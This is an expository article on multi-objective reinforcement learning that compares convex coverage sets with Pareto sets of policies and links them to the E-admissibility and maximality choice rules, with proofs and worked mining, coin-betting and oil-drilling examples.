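# Convex Coverage Sets and Pareto Sets of Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

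## Policies judged by several rewards, and two sets of candidates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Usually the reward is a single number per step. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate number for each thing that people care about. For a hydroelectric dam, these might be the energy it produces, the water that reaches farmers downstream and the risk of a flood. There is then rarely one best way of acting, or policy, so an algorithm may return a set of candidates for somebody to choose from later. The field mostly uses two such sets. The convex coverage set contains, for every weighted sum of the rewards, a policy that is best under that sum. The Pareto set contains every policy that no alternative matches on all the rewards and exceeds on at least one. The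 convex coverage set can leave out policies that are in the Pareto set, including the compromise that somebody wanted.

### From one reward to a vector

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy does not randomise, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

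Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks the reward once more for every step of delay. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{k+1}\right]$$

Values of this kind are ordinary numbers, so any two policies compare, and some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal.

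The multi-objective version changes only the reward, which becomes a list of $n$ numbers, one per objective. The same formula, applied to each objective separately, yields the value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = (V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_n^{\pi})$. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for some } j$$

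Dominance often leaves two policies unranked, because each is ahead somewhere. A weighted sum, or linear scalarization, ranks them all. It multiplies each entry of the value vector by a non-negative weight and adds up the results, with the weights themselves summing to 1:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = w_1 V_1^{\pi} + \dots + w_n V_n^{\pi}$$

Each weight sets how much one unit of its objective adds to the score. A more general utility function $u$ may combine the entries nonlinearly. Here $u$ acts on the value vector, which is an average over episodes (complete runs of the task). Averaging the utilities of single episodes instead can rank policies differently when $u$ is nonlinear, but not when $u$ is a weighted sum.

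### Why return a set at all

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected total of one scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) answer that converting several rewards into one takes two steps, either of which can fail. Someone must first choose a function that turns a value vector into one number, then build a single-reward problem whose additive totals agree with that number. They describe three scenarios in which this conversion is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

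In the unknown weights scenario, the right function is a weighted sum, but its weights are not known at planning time. One example is a public transport system that should cut both travel times and pollution. Economists can price the working time lost to travel, and the cost of pollution is what the operator pays for pollution credits, whose price changes daily on an open market. If the network is too complex to replan every morning, the operator can compute in advance a set of plans that contains a best plan for every price, then choose from it each day using the current price.

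A similar case arises with language models. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) score a model's answers on objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The weights are known only when a user states them in the prompt, for instance as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. A separate model for each weighting would need its own training run, so they train one model that takes the weights as part of its input.

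The decision support scenario covers cases where people can never state their weights. Suppose a new train line would speed up the network but block a beautiful view. Roijers and colleagues concede that one could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, but they object that this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. That is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, and harder still for a committee whose members disagree. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also object that an engineer who tunes a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable has made the trade-off on behalf of, say, a government, after seeing only a few of the possible policies. They cite work on a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. An early study got acceptable results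 with one combined reward, but a later one found better policies by trying several utility functions.

In the known weights scenario, the utility function is known from the start but is nonlinear. Suppose utility is the smaller of two totals, and the agent must choose between a last reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), for totals of (5, 5) and a utility of 5, because (4, 4) would give totals of (9, 4) and a utility of 4. If it has collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which gives a utility of 7 rather than 3. The best action therefore depends on past rewards, whereas standard methods calculate a state's value from the rewards that follow it.

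Problems with known weights therefore need special methods, but only one policy. A set of policies is useful when the weights become known later or when nobody can state them. The choice of set depends on which case applies, because weights that come later from market prices guarantee that the eventual score is a weighted sum, while a committee's unstated preferences may not take that form.

Hayes and colleagues extend the list with agents that ask for preferences while they learn, preferences that change over time (as when a new government inherits a military purchasing plan), and users who review their choice before acting on it. A review can change the objectives. In their example, a city compares traffic policies, notices high pollution around a school, and splits pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places.

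### A compromise that no weighting selects

A small mining problem, also from Roijers and colleagues, shows where the two sets part. A company can send its equipment to a site with only one mineral, to a site with only another, or to a site with some of both but less overall. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, because it goes some way towards satisfying clients who want different things. With invented quantities, in tonnes, the three policies have these value vectors:

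A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10), C = (4, 4)

Suppose these are the only policies available, so the company cannot, for example, draw lots between A and B. No policy dominates C, because A yields less of the second mineral and B yields less of the first.

With weight $w$ on the first mineral and $1-w$ on the second, A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$, and C scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$ whatever $w$ is. The scores of A and B add up to 10, so the better of them is at least 5. C therefore scores at least 1 less than the better of A and B under every weighting, even when the weights are equal.

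| Policy | Value vector | Score at weight w | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C, if the mixed site were richer | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a richer mixed site at (6, 6), C is optimal for $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6, because its value of 6 is then at least as high as A's $10w$ and B's $10(1-w)$. The threshold is (5, 5), where C would tie with both A and B at $w = 0.5$ and lose to one of them at any other $w$.

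Two drawings show this. In the first, each policy is a point, with the first mineral on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. A is on the horizontal axis at 10, B is on the vertical axis at 10, and the straight line between them passes through (5, 5). C lies below that line. Maximising a weighted sum is like laying a ruler across the page at a slope set by the weights and sliding it away from the origin until it touches only the last point. That point is A or B, or both at once, whatever the slope. A policy at (6, 6) would lie beyond the line, and it would be the last point the ruler touched at moderate slopes.

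The other drawing puts $w$ on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical, so each policy is a line. A rises from 0 to 10, B falls from 10 to 0, and they cross at a height of 5. The best available score at each $w$ is the higher of these two lines, which forms a V with its lowest point at 5. C is a flat line at height 4, so it is below the V everywhere. If C were at height 6 instead, it would be above the V for $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

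C loses by a wide margin, but no weighting would select it even at (4.9, 4.9), where it would trail A and B by only 0.1 at equal weights. Weighted sums can also select one compromise and miss another. Suppose the company could choose among A, B, a mixed site worth (6, 6) and a second mixed site worth (7.5, 3). Nothing dominates (7.5, 3), but no weighting selects it. It comes closest at $w = 0.6$, where it scores 5.7 and the best score is 6. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, state more generally that when only deterministic policies are allowed, some undominated policies may be optimal under no weighting.

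### Defining the sets

Roijers and colleagues start from the utility functions that a user might turn out to have. Let $\Pi$ be the set of available policies and $\mathcal{U}$ the class of utility functions under consideration. The undominated set holds every policy that is optimal for at least one of them:

$$U(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{for some } u \in \mathcal{U},\ u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi\}$$

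A coverage set is any subset of $U(\Pi)$ that contains at least one optimal policy for every $u$ in $\mathcal{U}$. Choosing only from a coverage set therefore loses no utility, whichever $u$ in $\mathcal{U}$ turns out to be the true utility function.

A coverage set can be smaller than the undominated set for two reasons. Several policies may share one value vector, in which case only one of them is needed. A policy may also be optimal only where another policy ties with it. For example, if D = (5, 5) is added to A and B, it is optimal at $w = 0.5$ and so belongs to the undominated set for weighted sums. But A and B also score 5 there, and together they cover every weighting without D. The undominated set is unique, but there can be several coverage sets, such as {A, B} and {A, B, D} here. Membership in either kind of set can also depend on the starting states, since the value vector averages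 over them.

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only weighted sums, the undominated set is what this field calls the convex hull:

$$CH(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{for some } \mathbf{w},\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi\}$$

The name "convex hull" is confusing because in geometry the convex hull of a set of points is the whole filled shape they span. If we added a worthless policy at (0, 0) to A, B and C, it would be a corner of the geometric hull. But no weighting makes it the best policy, so it isn't in the hull as this field uses the term.

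A convex coverage set is a subset of the convex hull that contains, for every $\mathbf{w}$, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. In the mining problem it is {A, B}. Some papers define the term more narrowly. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), which trades off safety, time and energy in truck driving, reserves it for the smallest such set. Among deterministic stationary policies, the hull and the coverage set often differ so little that authors use the names interchangeably. If policies may randomise, the hull can contain infinitely many of them, but a finite convex coverage set still exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

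When an objective has zero weight, a dominated policy can tie with the policy that dominates it. Qiu and colleagues describe a choice that includes the value vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). These tie when all the weight is on the first objective, although (0.8, 0.7) dominates. The usual remedy is to require strictly positive weights when defining the hull. A finite set that covers every positive weighting also covers those with zeros, because the best attainable score varies continuously with the weights.

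The Pareto set drops the reference to weights and keeps every policy that no available policy dominates:

$$P(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ has } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

Roijers and colleagues call the Pareto set of policies the Pareto front, whereas Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use "front" only for the value vectors, which is more convenient. A Pareto coverage set is a subset of the Pareto set that contains, for every available policy, one that dominates it or has the same value vector. It can leave out only policies with the same value vector as one it keeps. In the mining problem, the only Pareto coverage set is {A, B, C}.

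When all weights are positive, the convex hull lies inside the Pareto set. If $\pi'$ dominated $\pi$, it would have a higher weighted sum under every positive weighting, so $\pi$ could not be optimal for any of them. The Pareto set can also contain policies outside the convex hull, such as C. An undominated policy is called supported if some weighting makes it optimal and unsupported otherwise, so C is unsupported.

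Nonlinear utility functions can still choose C. For example, a utility equal to the smaller of the two entries plus one hundredth of their sum rises whenever either entry rises, and it gives C 4.08 against 0.1 for A or B. Roijers and colleagues report a result by Perny and Weng that a function of this general kind, the Tchebycheff function, can make any undominated policy optimal with suitable weights. So if we know only that more of each reward is better, we cannot safely discard any value vector on the Pareto front. If we also know that the score will be a weighted sum, we can discard every unsupported one. Decision theorists have long called the two tests E-admissibility, which means being best under some admissible weighting, and maximality, which means having no single rival that is better under all admissible weightings.

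## Two choice rules behind the two sets: E-admissibility and maximality

Suppose the owner of the mining company can rule out some weightings of the two minerals but cannot settle on one. Let $W$ be the set of weightings that remain, the admissible ones. Under E-admissibility, the owner keeps a policy $\pi$ if

$$\text{for some } \mathbf{w} \in W, \text{ for every } \pi' \in \Pi: \quad \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

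Under maximality, the owner keeps $\pi$ if

$$\text{for every } \pi' \in \Pi, \text{ for some } \mathbf{w} \in W: \quad \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

The two rules differ only in the order of "for some" and "for every", as in the formulas De Bock (2020) gives for them in *Archimedean Choice Functions*. A policy is E-admissible if there is a single weighting under which it does at least as well as every alternative. Maximality is the same except that the weighting can be different for each alternative.

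The mixed site C = (4, 4) shows the difference between the two rules. At $w = 0.3$ it scores 4 against 3 for A = (10, 0), and at $w = 0.7$ it scores 4 against 3 for B = (0, 10). Neither A nor B beats C under every weighting, so C is maximal. But no weighting makes C the best of the three, so it is not E-admissible. With only one alternative, the rules agree, because both require only some weighting under which C scores at least as high as that alternative. C is therefore E-admissible when the choice is between A and C or between B and C, but not when all three are available.

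Both rules usually leave several policies, and neither ranks them. De Bock interprets the remaining options as those we don't have enough information to choose between.

### From uncertain probabilities to uncertain weights

The rules come from a different problem, choosing between bets when the evidence does not determine the probabilities. A bet yields some utility in each possible state of the world, and a probability distribution over the states gives the bet an expected utility. A credal set is the set of distributions that a person still regards as permissible. The "E" in E-admissibility stands for "expectation".

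*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) traces E-admissibility to two lines in *Rational Decisions* (1952), a paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The philosopher Isaac Levi turned the idea into a theory of choice, first in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and then in the book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) established maximality in this field. According to Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), the word "maximal" comes from Amartya Sen's work on social choice. In 1980 Levi called maximal options "E-undominated" and accepted maximality as a rule in certain special cases. Criticism from the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld later persuaded Levi to require E-admissibility in all cases.

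Probabilities and weights are both non-negative and sum to 1, so anything proved about one problem also holds for the other.

| Choosing between bets | Choosing between policies |
|---|---|
| State of the world | Objective |
| Payoff in that state | Expected total reward on that objective |
| Probability of the state | Weight on the objective |
| Expected utility | Weighted sum |
| Credal set | Set $W$ of admissible weightings |

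The mining problem already appears as a choice between bets in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003). The paper compares a bet that pays (1, 0), one that pays (0, 1) and a sure 0.4, which are A, B and C divided by ten. It finds that when the probability of the first state ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, the sure 0.4 is maximal but not E-admissible.

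Unlike a bettor, who receives the payoff only for the state that occurs, the mining company receives both minerals. The coin toss also settles the bettor's uncertainty, whereas no event has to reveal a correct weighting. Levi's version of the theory does not need the analogy, because it allows a set of permissible utility functions as well as a set of permissible probabilities. Levi calls an option V-admissible if it is best under at least one permissible valuation, and V-maximal if no other option is better under all of them. Each weighting in $W$ can serve directly as such a valuation.

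### Six bets on a coin

An example from Troffaes shows how the rules work. A coin lands heads with a probability $p$ somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. Six bets are available, and none is at least as good as another on both heads and tails.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | p = 0.28 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.00 | 2.80 | E-admissible and maximal |
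| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 2.88 | 2.00 | 1.20 | E-admissible and maximal |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.50 | 2.70 | E-admissible and maximal |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 2.30 | 1.75 | 1.25 | Neither |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximal only |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 2.78 | Neither |

Option 2 is best when $p$ is below 0.4, option 3 when $p$ is between 0.4 and $2/3$, and option 1 when $p$ is above $2/3$, so these three are the E-admissible options.

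Option 5 yields 2.35 either way. It beats option 3 when $p$ is below 0.35, option 2 when $p$ is above 0.4125, and each of options 1, 4 and 6 somewhere in the range. It is maximal because no single other option beats it throughout the range. But it is not E-admissible, because it never beats both options 2 and 3 at the same $p$.

Both rules exclude option 6, because option 1 beats it at every $p$ in the range, and option 4, because option 5 does the same to it. No other option beats option 4 at every $p$, so option 4 would be maximal if option 5 were unavailable. An option that is never best, such as option 5, can therefore still determine which others survive a pairwise test. A program that removed such options before testing for maximality could return the wrong set.

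Suppose the bettor can also draw lots, taking option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80%. On heads this yields 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and on tails 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. The lottery is therefore worth 2.4 whatever $p$ is, more than option 5's 2.35. For this reason, Troffaes suggests that perhaps we should not regard option 5 as optimal. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option at every $p$, because at some $p$ that option scores at least as much as every alternative, and so at least as much as any average of them.

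Maximality is also less sensitive to how good a compromise is. Over the full range of weights, a mixed site worth either (4, 4) or (6, 6) beats A at some weights and loses to it at others, and the same is true against B. Maximality therefore keeps the mixed site in either case, while E-admissibility keeps it only at (6, 6). Levi makes this point with a choice between two gambles, which win on opposite outcomes, and refusing both. If each gamble wins \$55 or loses \$45, refusing is never best. If each wins \$45 or loses \$55, refusing is best when the outcomes are about equally likely. Refusing is maximal in both cases, and Levi counts this insensitivity against the rule.

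### When the two rules agree

Every E-admissible option is maximal, because a weighting in $W$ that makes an option best also makes it at least as good as each alternative. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) cites Walley for this result and uses it to skip the maximality test for options already found to be E-admissible.

The converse fails for C and for option 5. It holds if the available value vectors form a convex set and $W$ is closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and closed if it includes its boundary. The result is Walley's, and Schervish and colleagues give their own proof. The proof below uses only the fact that we can always fit a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) between two convex sets that do not overlap.

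Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the convex set of available value vectors, and let $\mathbf{a}$ be one that is maximal. Let $K$ be the set of changes that would raise the score under every admissible weighting:

$$K = \{\mathbf{d} : \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d} > 0 \text{ for every } \mathbf{w} \in W\}$$

$K$ is convex, because an average of two such changes also raises every score. The changes that are actually available from $\mathbf{a}$, namely $\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}$ for each $\mathbf{v}$ in $\mathcal{V}$, form a convex set too. Since $\mathbf{a}$ is maximal, none of them is in $K$. A hyperplane therefore separates the two sets, which means that there is a nonzero vector $\mathbf{u}$ with

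$$\mathbf{u} \cdot (\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}) \le 0 \text{ for every } \mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{V}, \qquad \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{d} \ge 0 \text{ for every } \mathbf{d} \in K$$

The dividing value is 0 because staying at $\mathbf{a}$ is allowed and counts as zero change, and $K$ contains changes arbitrarily close to zero.

The inequality on the left means that $\mathbf{a}$ has the highest score when $\mathbf{u}$ supplies the weights. We still need to show that $\mathbf{u}$, rescaled so that its entries sum to 1, belongs to $W$. Suppose it does not. Then $\mathbf{u}$ is outside the closed convex cone formed by the non-negative multiples of the weightings in $W$. Another hyperplane separates $\mathbf{u}$ from this cone, so there is a vector $\mathbf{d}$ with $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{d} < 0$ but $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d} \ge 0$ for every $\mathbf{w}$ in $W$. Adding a tiny amount $\varepsilon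 > 0$ to each entry of $\mathbf{d}$ raises $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ by $\varepsilon$, because the weights in $\mathbf{w}$ sum to 1. The new vector therefore has a positive dot product with every $\mathbf{w}$ in $W$, so it is in $K$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, its dot product with $\mathbf{u}$ is still negative, which contradicts the inequality on the right. So the rescaled $\mathbf{u}$ is in $W$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is E-admissible.

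In the mining problem, allowing lotteries between the sites makes the set of value vectors convex. A fair draw between A and B is worth (5, 5) on average, which beats C by 1 at every weighting, so C is no longer maximal. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that when $W$ is closed and convex, any option that is not E-admissible loses, at every weighting in $W$, to some lottery over the E-admissible options. The case for the convex coverage set also depends on which policies an agent can use and whether their value vectors form a convex set.

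$W$ has to be convex as well. Suppose two advisers propose weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the first mineral, and the owner admits exactly these two. The richer mixed site at (6, 6) scores 6 under both, but B scores 7 at 0.3 and A scores 7 at 0.7, so the mixed site is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because no lottery over the three sites beats it under both weightings. If the owner also admits all the weights between 0.3 and 0.7, the mixed site becomes E-admissible, because it is best from 0.4 to 0.6. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992) give a similar example with probabilities. They argue against automatically adding the intermediate probabilities, because doing so can leave a person undecided among more options than the information warrants.

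### The full range of weights, and its edges

Let $W$ contain every weighting with strictly positive entries. The E-admissible policies are then the convex hull, by definition. Dropping policies that are redundant because they tie with those kept leaves a convex coverage set.

The maximal policies are exactly the Pareto set. If $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$, it scores higher under every positive weighting, so $\pi$ is not maximal. If $\pi'$ has a different value vector and does not dominate $\pi$, it is worse on at least one objective, and $\pi$ scores higher under a weighting that puts nearly all the weight on that objective. So a policy beats $\pi$ under all positive weightings only if it dominates $\pi$.

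If $W$ also contains weightings with zeros, ties let in dominated policies. A site worth (10, 0) is E-admissible, and hence maximal, even when a site worth (10, 3) is available, because the two tie when all the weight is on the first mineral. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe the same problem in a group. Two members consider two actions tied for best, while a third thinks only one of them is best. A weighting that gives the third member zero weight permits the other action, which the group has no reason to take.

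Troffaes removes dominated options before applying either rule, and Walley builds their removal into the definition of maximality. Requiring strictly positive weights instead can give a different answer. Suppose all three sites in the mining problem also yield 10 tonnes of a third mineral, so C is worth (4, 4, 10). Nothing dominates C, and it ties for best when all the weight is on the third mineral, so it is E-admissible if we only remove dominated options. With strictly positive weights, A or B always beats it. For a finite set of policies, strictly positive weights seem better, because a tie on an objective where the policies do not differ is a poor reason to keep a policy.

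If all weights must be positive, $W$ no longer includes its boundary and the proof above does not apply. Suppose the company can divide its equipment so finely that the available value vectors fill a quarter disc of radius 10, whose arc runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Every point on the arc is undominated, including (10, 0), because no other point yields 10 of the first mineral. But if the second mineral has any positive weight, some point further along the arc scores higher than (10, 0). So (10, 0) is maximal but not E-admissible, even though the set is convex.

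This cannot happen on a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces such as the one formed by all lotteries over finitely many policies. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that every undominated point of a polytope is best under some strictly positive weighting. It can happen on a curved set, but Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that every undominated point of a closed, bounded convex set is at least a limit of points that are best under strictly positive weightings. For example, the best point on the arc approaches (10, 0) as $w$ approaches 1. Later theorems, including those in *Existence and Density Theorems of Henig Global Proper Efficient Points* (2024), extend this kind of result to infinite-dimensional spaces.

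With three or more objectives, some limit points can be dominated, so adding all of them does not always give the Pareto set. Che and colleagues give the example of a tilted cone on which one limit point is dominated. They describe the Pareto set exactly by using several rounds of weighting. Each round keeps only the points with the highest weighted score, and the last round must use strictly positive weights. A point of a closed convex set is undominated exactly when some such sequence of rounds keeps it. For example, given (10, 0) and (10, 3), a round with all the weight on the first mineral keeps both points, and a round with strictly positive weights then keeps only (10, 3).

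In a convex set, the points that are best under some strictly positive weighting are exactly those that are properly efficient, a term Arthur Geoffrion defined in 1968. An undominated point is properly efficient if there is some fixed number $M$ such that, whenever an alternative gains on one objective, it loses on some other objective, and the gain is at most $M$ times that loss. The point (10, 0) on the arc fails this test. Moving to about (9.95, 1) gains 20 tonnes of the second mineral for each tonne of the first given up, moving to about (9.9995, 0.1) gains 200, and the rate keeps rising without limit as the move gets smaller. An owner who still wanted (10, 0) would have to turn down arbitrarily favourable exchanges, so leaving it out of the candidates rarely matters.

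Schervish and colleagues show that the two rules can disagree even when lotteries are allowed, if $W$ is neither open nor closed. Their example has three options, with values (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2) on three objectives, and $W$ is a triangle of weightings with part of one edge missing. The third option ties for best along the missing stretch and is not best anywhere else in the triangle, so it is not E-admissible. Yet no lottery over the other two options beats it at every weighting in $W$, so it is maximal even with lotteries. Restoring the single weighting (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), at the end of the missing stretch, makes it E-admissible. The example matters little in practice, because nobody states preferences precisely enough to include one point on an edge and exclude its neighbours.

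### Narrowing the range of weights

Under both rules, removing weightings from $W$ can only shrink the set of survivors, since each survivor needs weightings in $W$ to support it. One set can shrink while the other stays the same. C ties with A at $w = 0.4$ and beats it at lower weights, and it ties with B at $w = 0.6$ and beats it at higher weights. So C is maximal as long as $W$ contains some weight of 0.4 or less and some weight of 0.6 or more.

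| Admissible weights on the first mineral | E-admissible | Maximal | Under either rule, if C were (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 1 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | A, B | A, B | C |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | B | B | B, C |

Between 0.45 and 0.55, A and B both score at least 4.5, so each beats C's 4 and C is not maximal. The richer mixed site scores 6 while A and B score at most 5.5, so it becomes the only candidate. A mixed site worth (4.9, 4.9) would still be maximal over this range, because it beats A at 0.45 and B at 0.55.

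The owner can narrow the range of weights without naming any. Preferring 7 tonnes of the first mineral to 3 tonnes of the second implies $7w \ge 3(1-w)$, which gives $w \ge 0.3$. Preferring 7 tonnes of the second to 3 tonnes of the first gives $w \le 0.7$. Comparisons like these also avoid errors when units change. If someone recorded the first mineral in kilograms, the same two preferences would give a range of roughly 0.0004 to 0.0023 instead of 0.3 to 0.7. The full range of positive weights does not depend on the units.

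*Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (Marinescu, Razak and Wilson, 2012) presents an algorithm that uses such statements. An influence diagram is a graph of the decisions, chance events and payoffs in a problem. The user states a preference between a few pairs of value vectors, and the algorithm infers further preferences and removes the policies they rule out. In the paper's tests, even a few statements greatly reduced the number of undominated value vectors.

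One of their small examples shows why. A prospector decides whether to pay for a seismic test and whether to drill for oil, and cares about both profit and environmental damage. Four policies are undominated:

| Policy | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then drill unless the result is bad | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, then drill only if the result is very good | 11 | 12.78 |
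| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 |

Profit has weight $w$ and avoiding damage has weight $1-w$. Drilling only after a very good result beats drilling without a test only when $w$ is below about 0.14, and it beats doing nothing only when $w$ is above about 0.54. No weighting makes it the best policy, so it is not E-admissible, though it is maximal over the full range of weightings. If the prospector says that five units of profit outweigh one unit of damage, then $w$ is at least one sixth. Drilling without a test is then better at every remaining weighting, so drilling only after a very good result is no longer maximal.

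## The case for the convex coverage set

The prospector's one remark about profit and damage ruled out a drilling policy. Roijers and colleagues use this kind of knowledge about the user earlier, to decide which set an algorithm should compute. Their "utility-based approach" derives the set from what we know about the user's utility function and which policies the user would accept, whereas much of the literature takes it as an axiom that the Pareto set is the solution to a multi-objective problem.

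The approach assumes that someone picks a single policy before the agent starts work, and that they do so by applying some utility function to the value vectors, even if only implicitly. A coverage set for the utility functions this person might have is then enough.

The convex coverage set can be far smaller than the Pareto set. Suppose the mining equipment visits ten sites in turn, which hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 tonnes, and at each site the company extracts either the first mineral or the second. There are 1,024 plans, worth (1023, 0), (1022, 1), down to (0, 1023), and none dominates another. But if the company will sell everything at market prices, it needs only the plan that always extracts the first mineral and the plan that always extracts the second.

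### Six cases, one of which needs the Pareto set

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by whether the user needs one policy or several, whether utility is a weighted sum of the rewards or can be any function that never falls when a reward rises, and whether the policy may randomise.

| Utility function | Randomising | One policy (weights known) | Several policies (weights unknown or unstated) |
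|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | Forbidden | One deterministic policy, perhaps non-stationary | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
| Any increasing function | Allowed | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |

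A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. In the mining problem, suppose the owner's utility is the smaller of the two expected totals. Without mixing, the best choice is C = (4, 4), with a utility of 4. Choosing between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10) with equal probability gives expected totals of (5, 5), with a utility of 5.

A Pareto coverage set is needed in only one of the six cases, where the user wants several policies, utility may be nonlinear, and policies must be deterministic. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising because Pareto optimality is the most common solution concept in the field, and they knew of no earlier paper that had stated this explicitly.

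Knowing more about the utility function can shrink the set further. Fairness, for example, is the assumption that, of two value vectors with the same total, the more even one is better. If the mining company may draw lots between A and B, this assumption leaves only one candidate, a draw with equal odds, which has an expected value of (5, 5).

### A deterministic policy for every weighting

The top row of the table follows from a property of weighted sums. Weighting the totals gives the same result as weighting each step's rewards and then adding them up:

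$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} \, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right]$$

For any fixed $\mathbf{w}$, replacing the reward vector with the number $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ gives an ordinary Markov decision process. Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for that process, even among policies that randomise or depend on history. Since this holds for every $\mathbf{w}$, a convex coverage set of the deterministic stationary policies is also a convex coverage set of all policies. It is also finite, because a task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. For example, a task with 10 states and 3 actions has $3^{10}$ = 59,049 of them, however many weightings there are.

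This step requires finitely many states and actions, and a score that is a weighted sum. If the score is instead the smaller of two totals, it may not equal the sum of the scores of the individual rewards. For example, rewards of (3, 0) and then (0, 3) each score 0, but their total, (3, 3), scores 3.

### Filling the gaps with lotteries

The bottom right cell of the table is more surprising, because utility there can be nonlinear and a convex coverage set is still enough. The reason is that the value vector of a mixture policy is the average of the value vectors it draws from, weighted by their probabilities:

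$$\mathbf{V}^{\text{mix}} = p_1 \mathbf{V}^{\pi_1} + \dots + p_m \mathbf{V}^{\pi_m}$$

If the mining company picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, it expects $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$. Every $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a lottery that dominates C.

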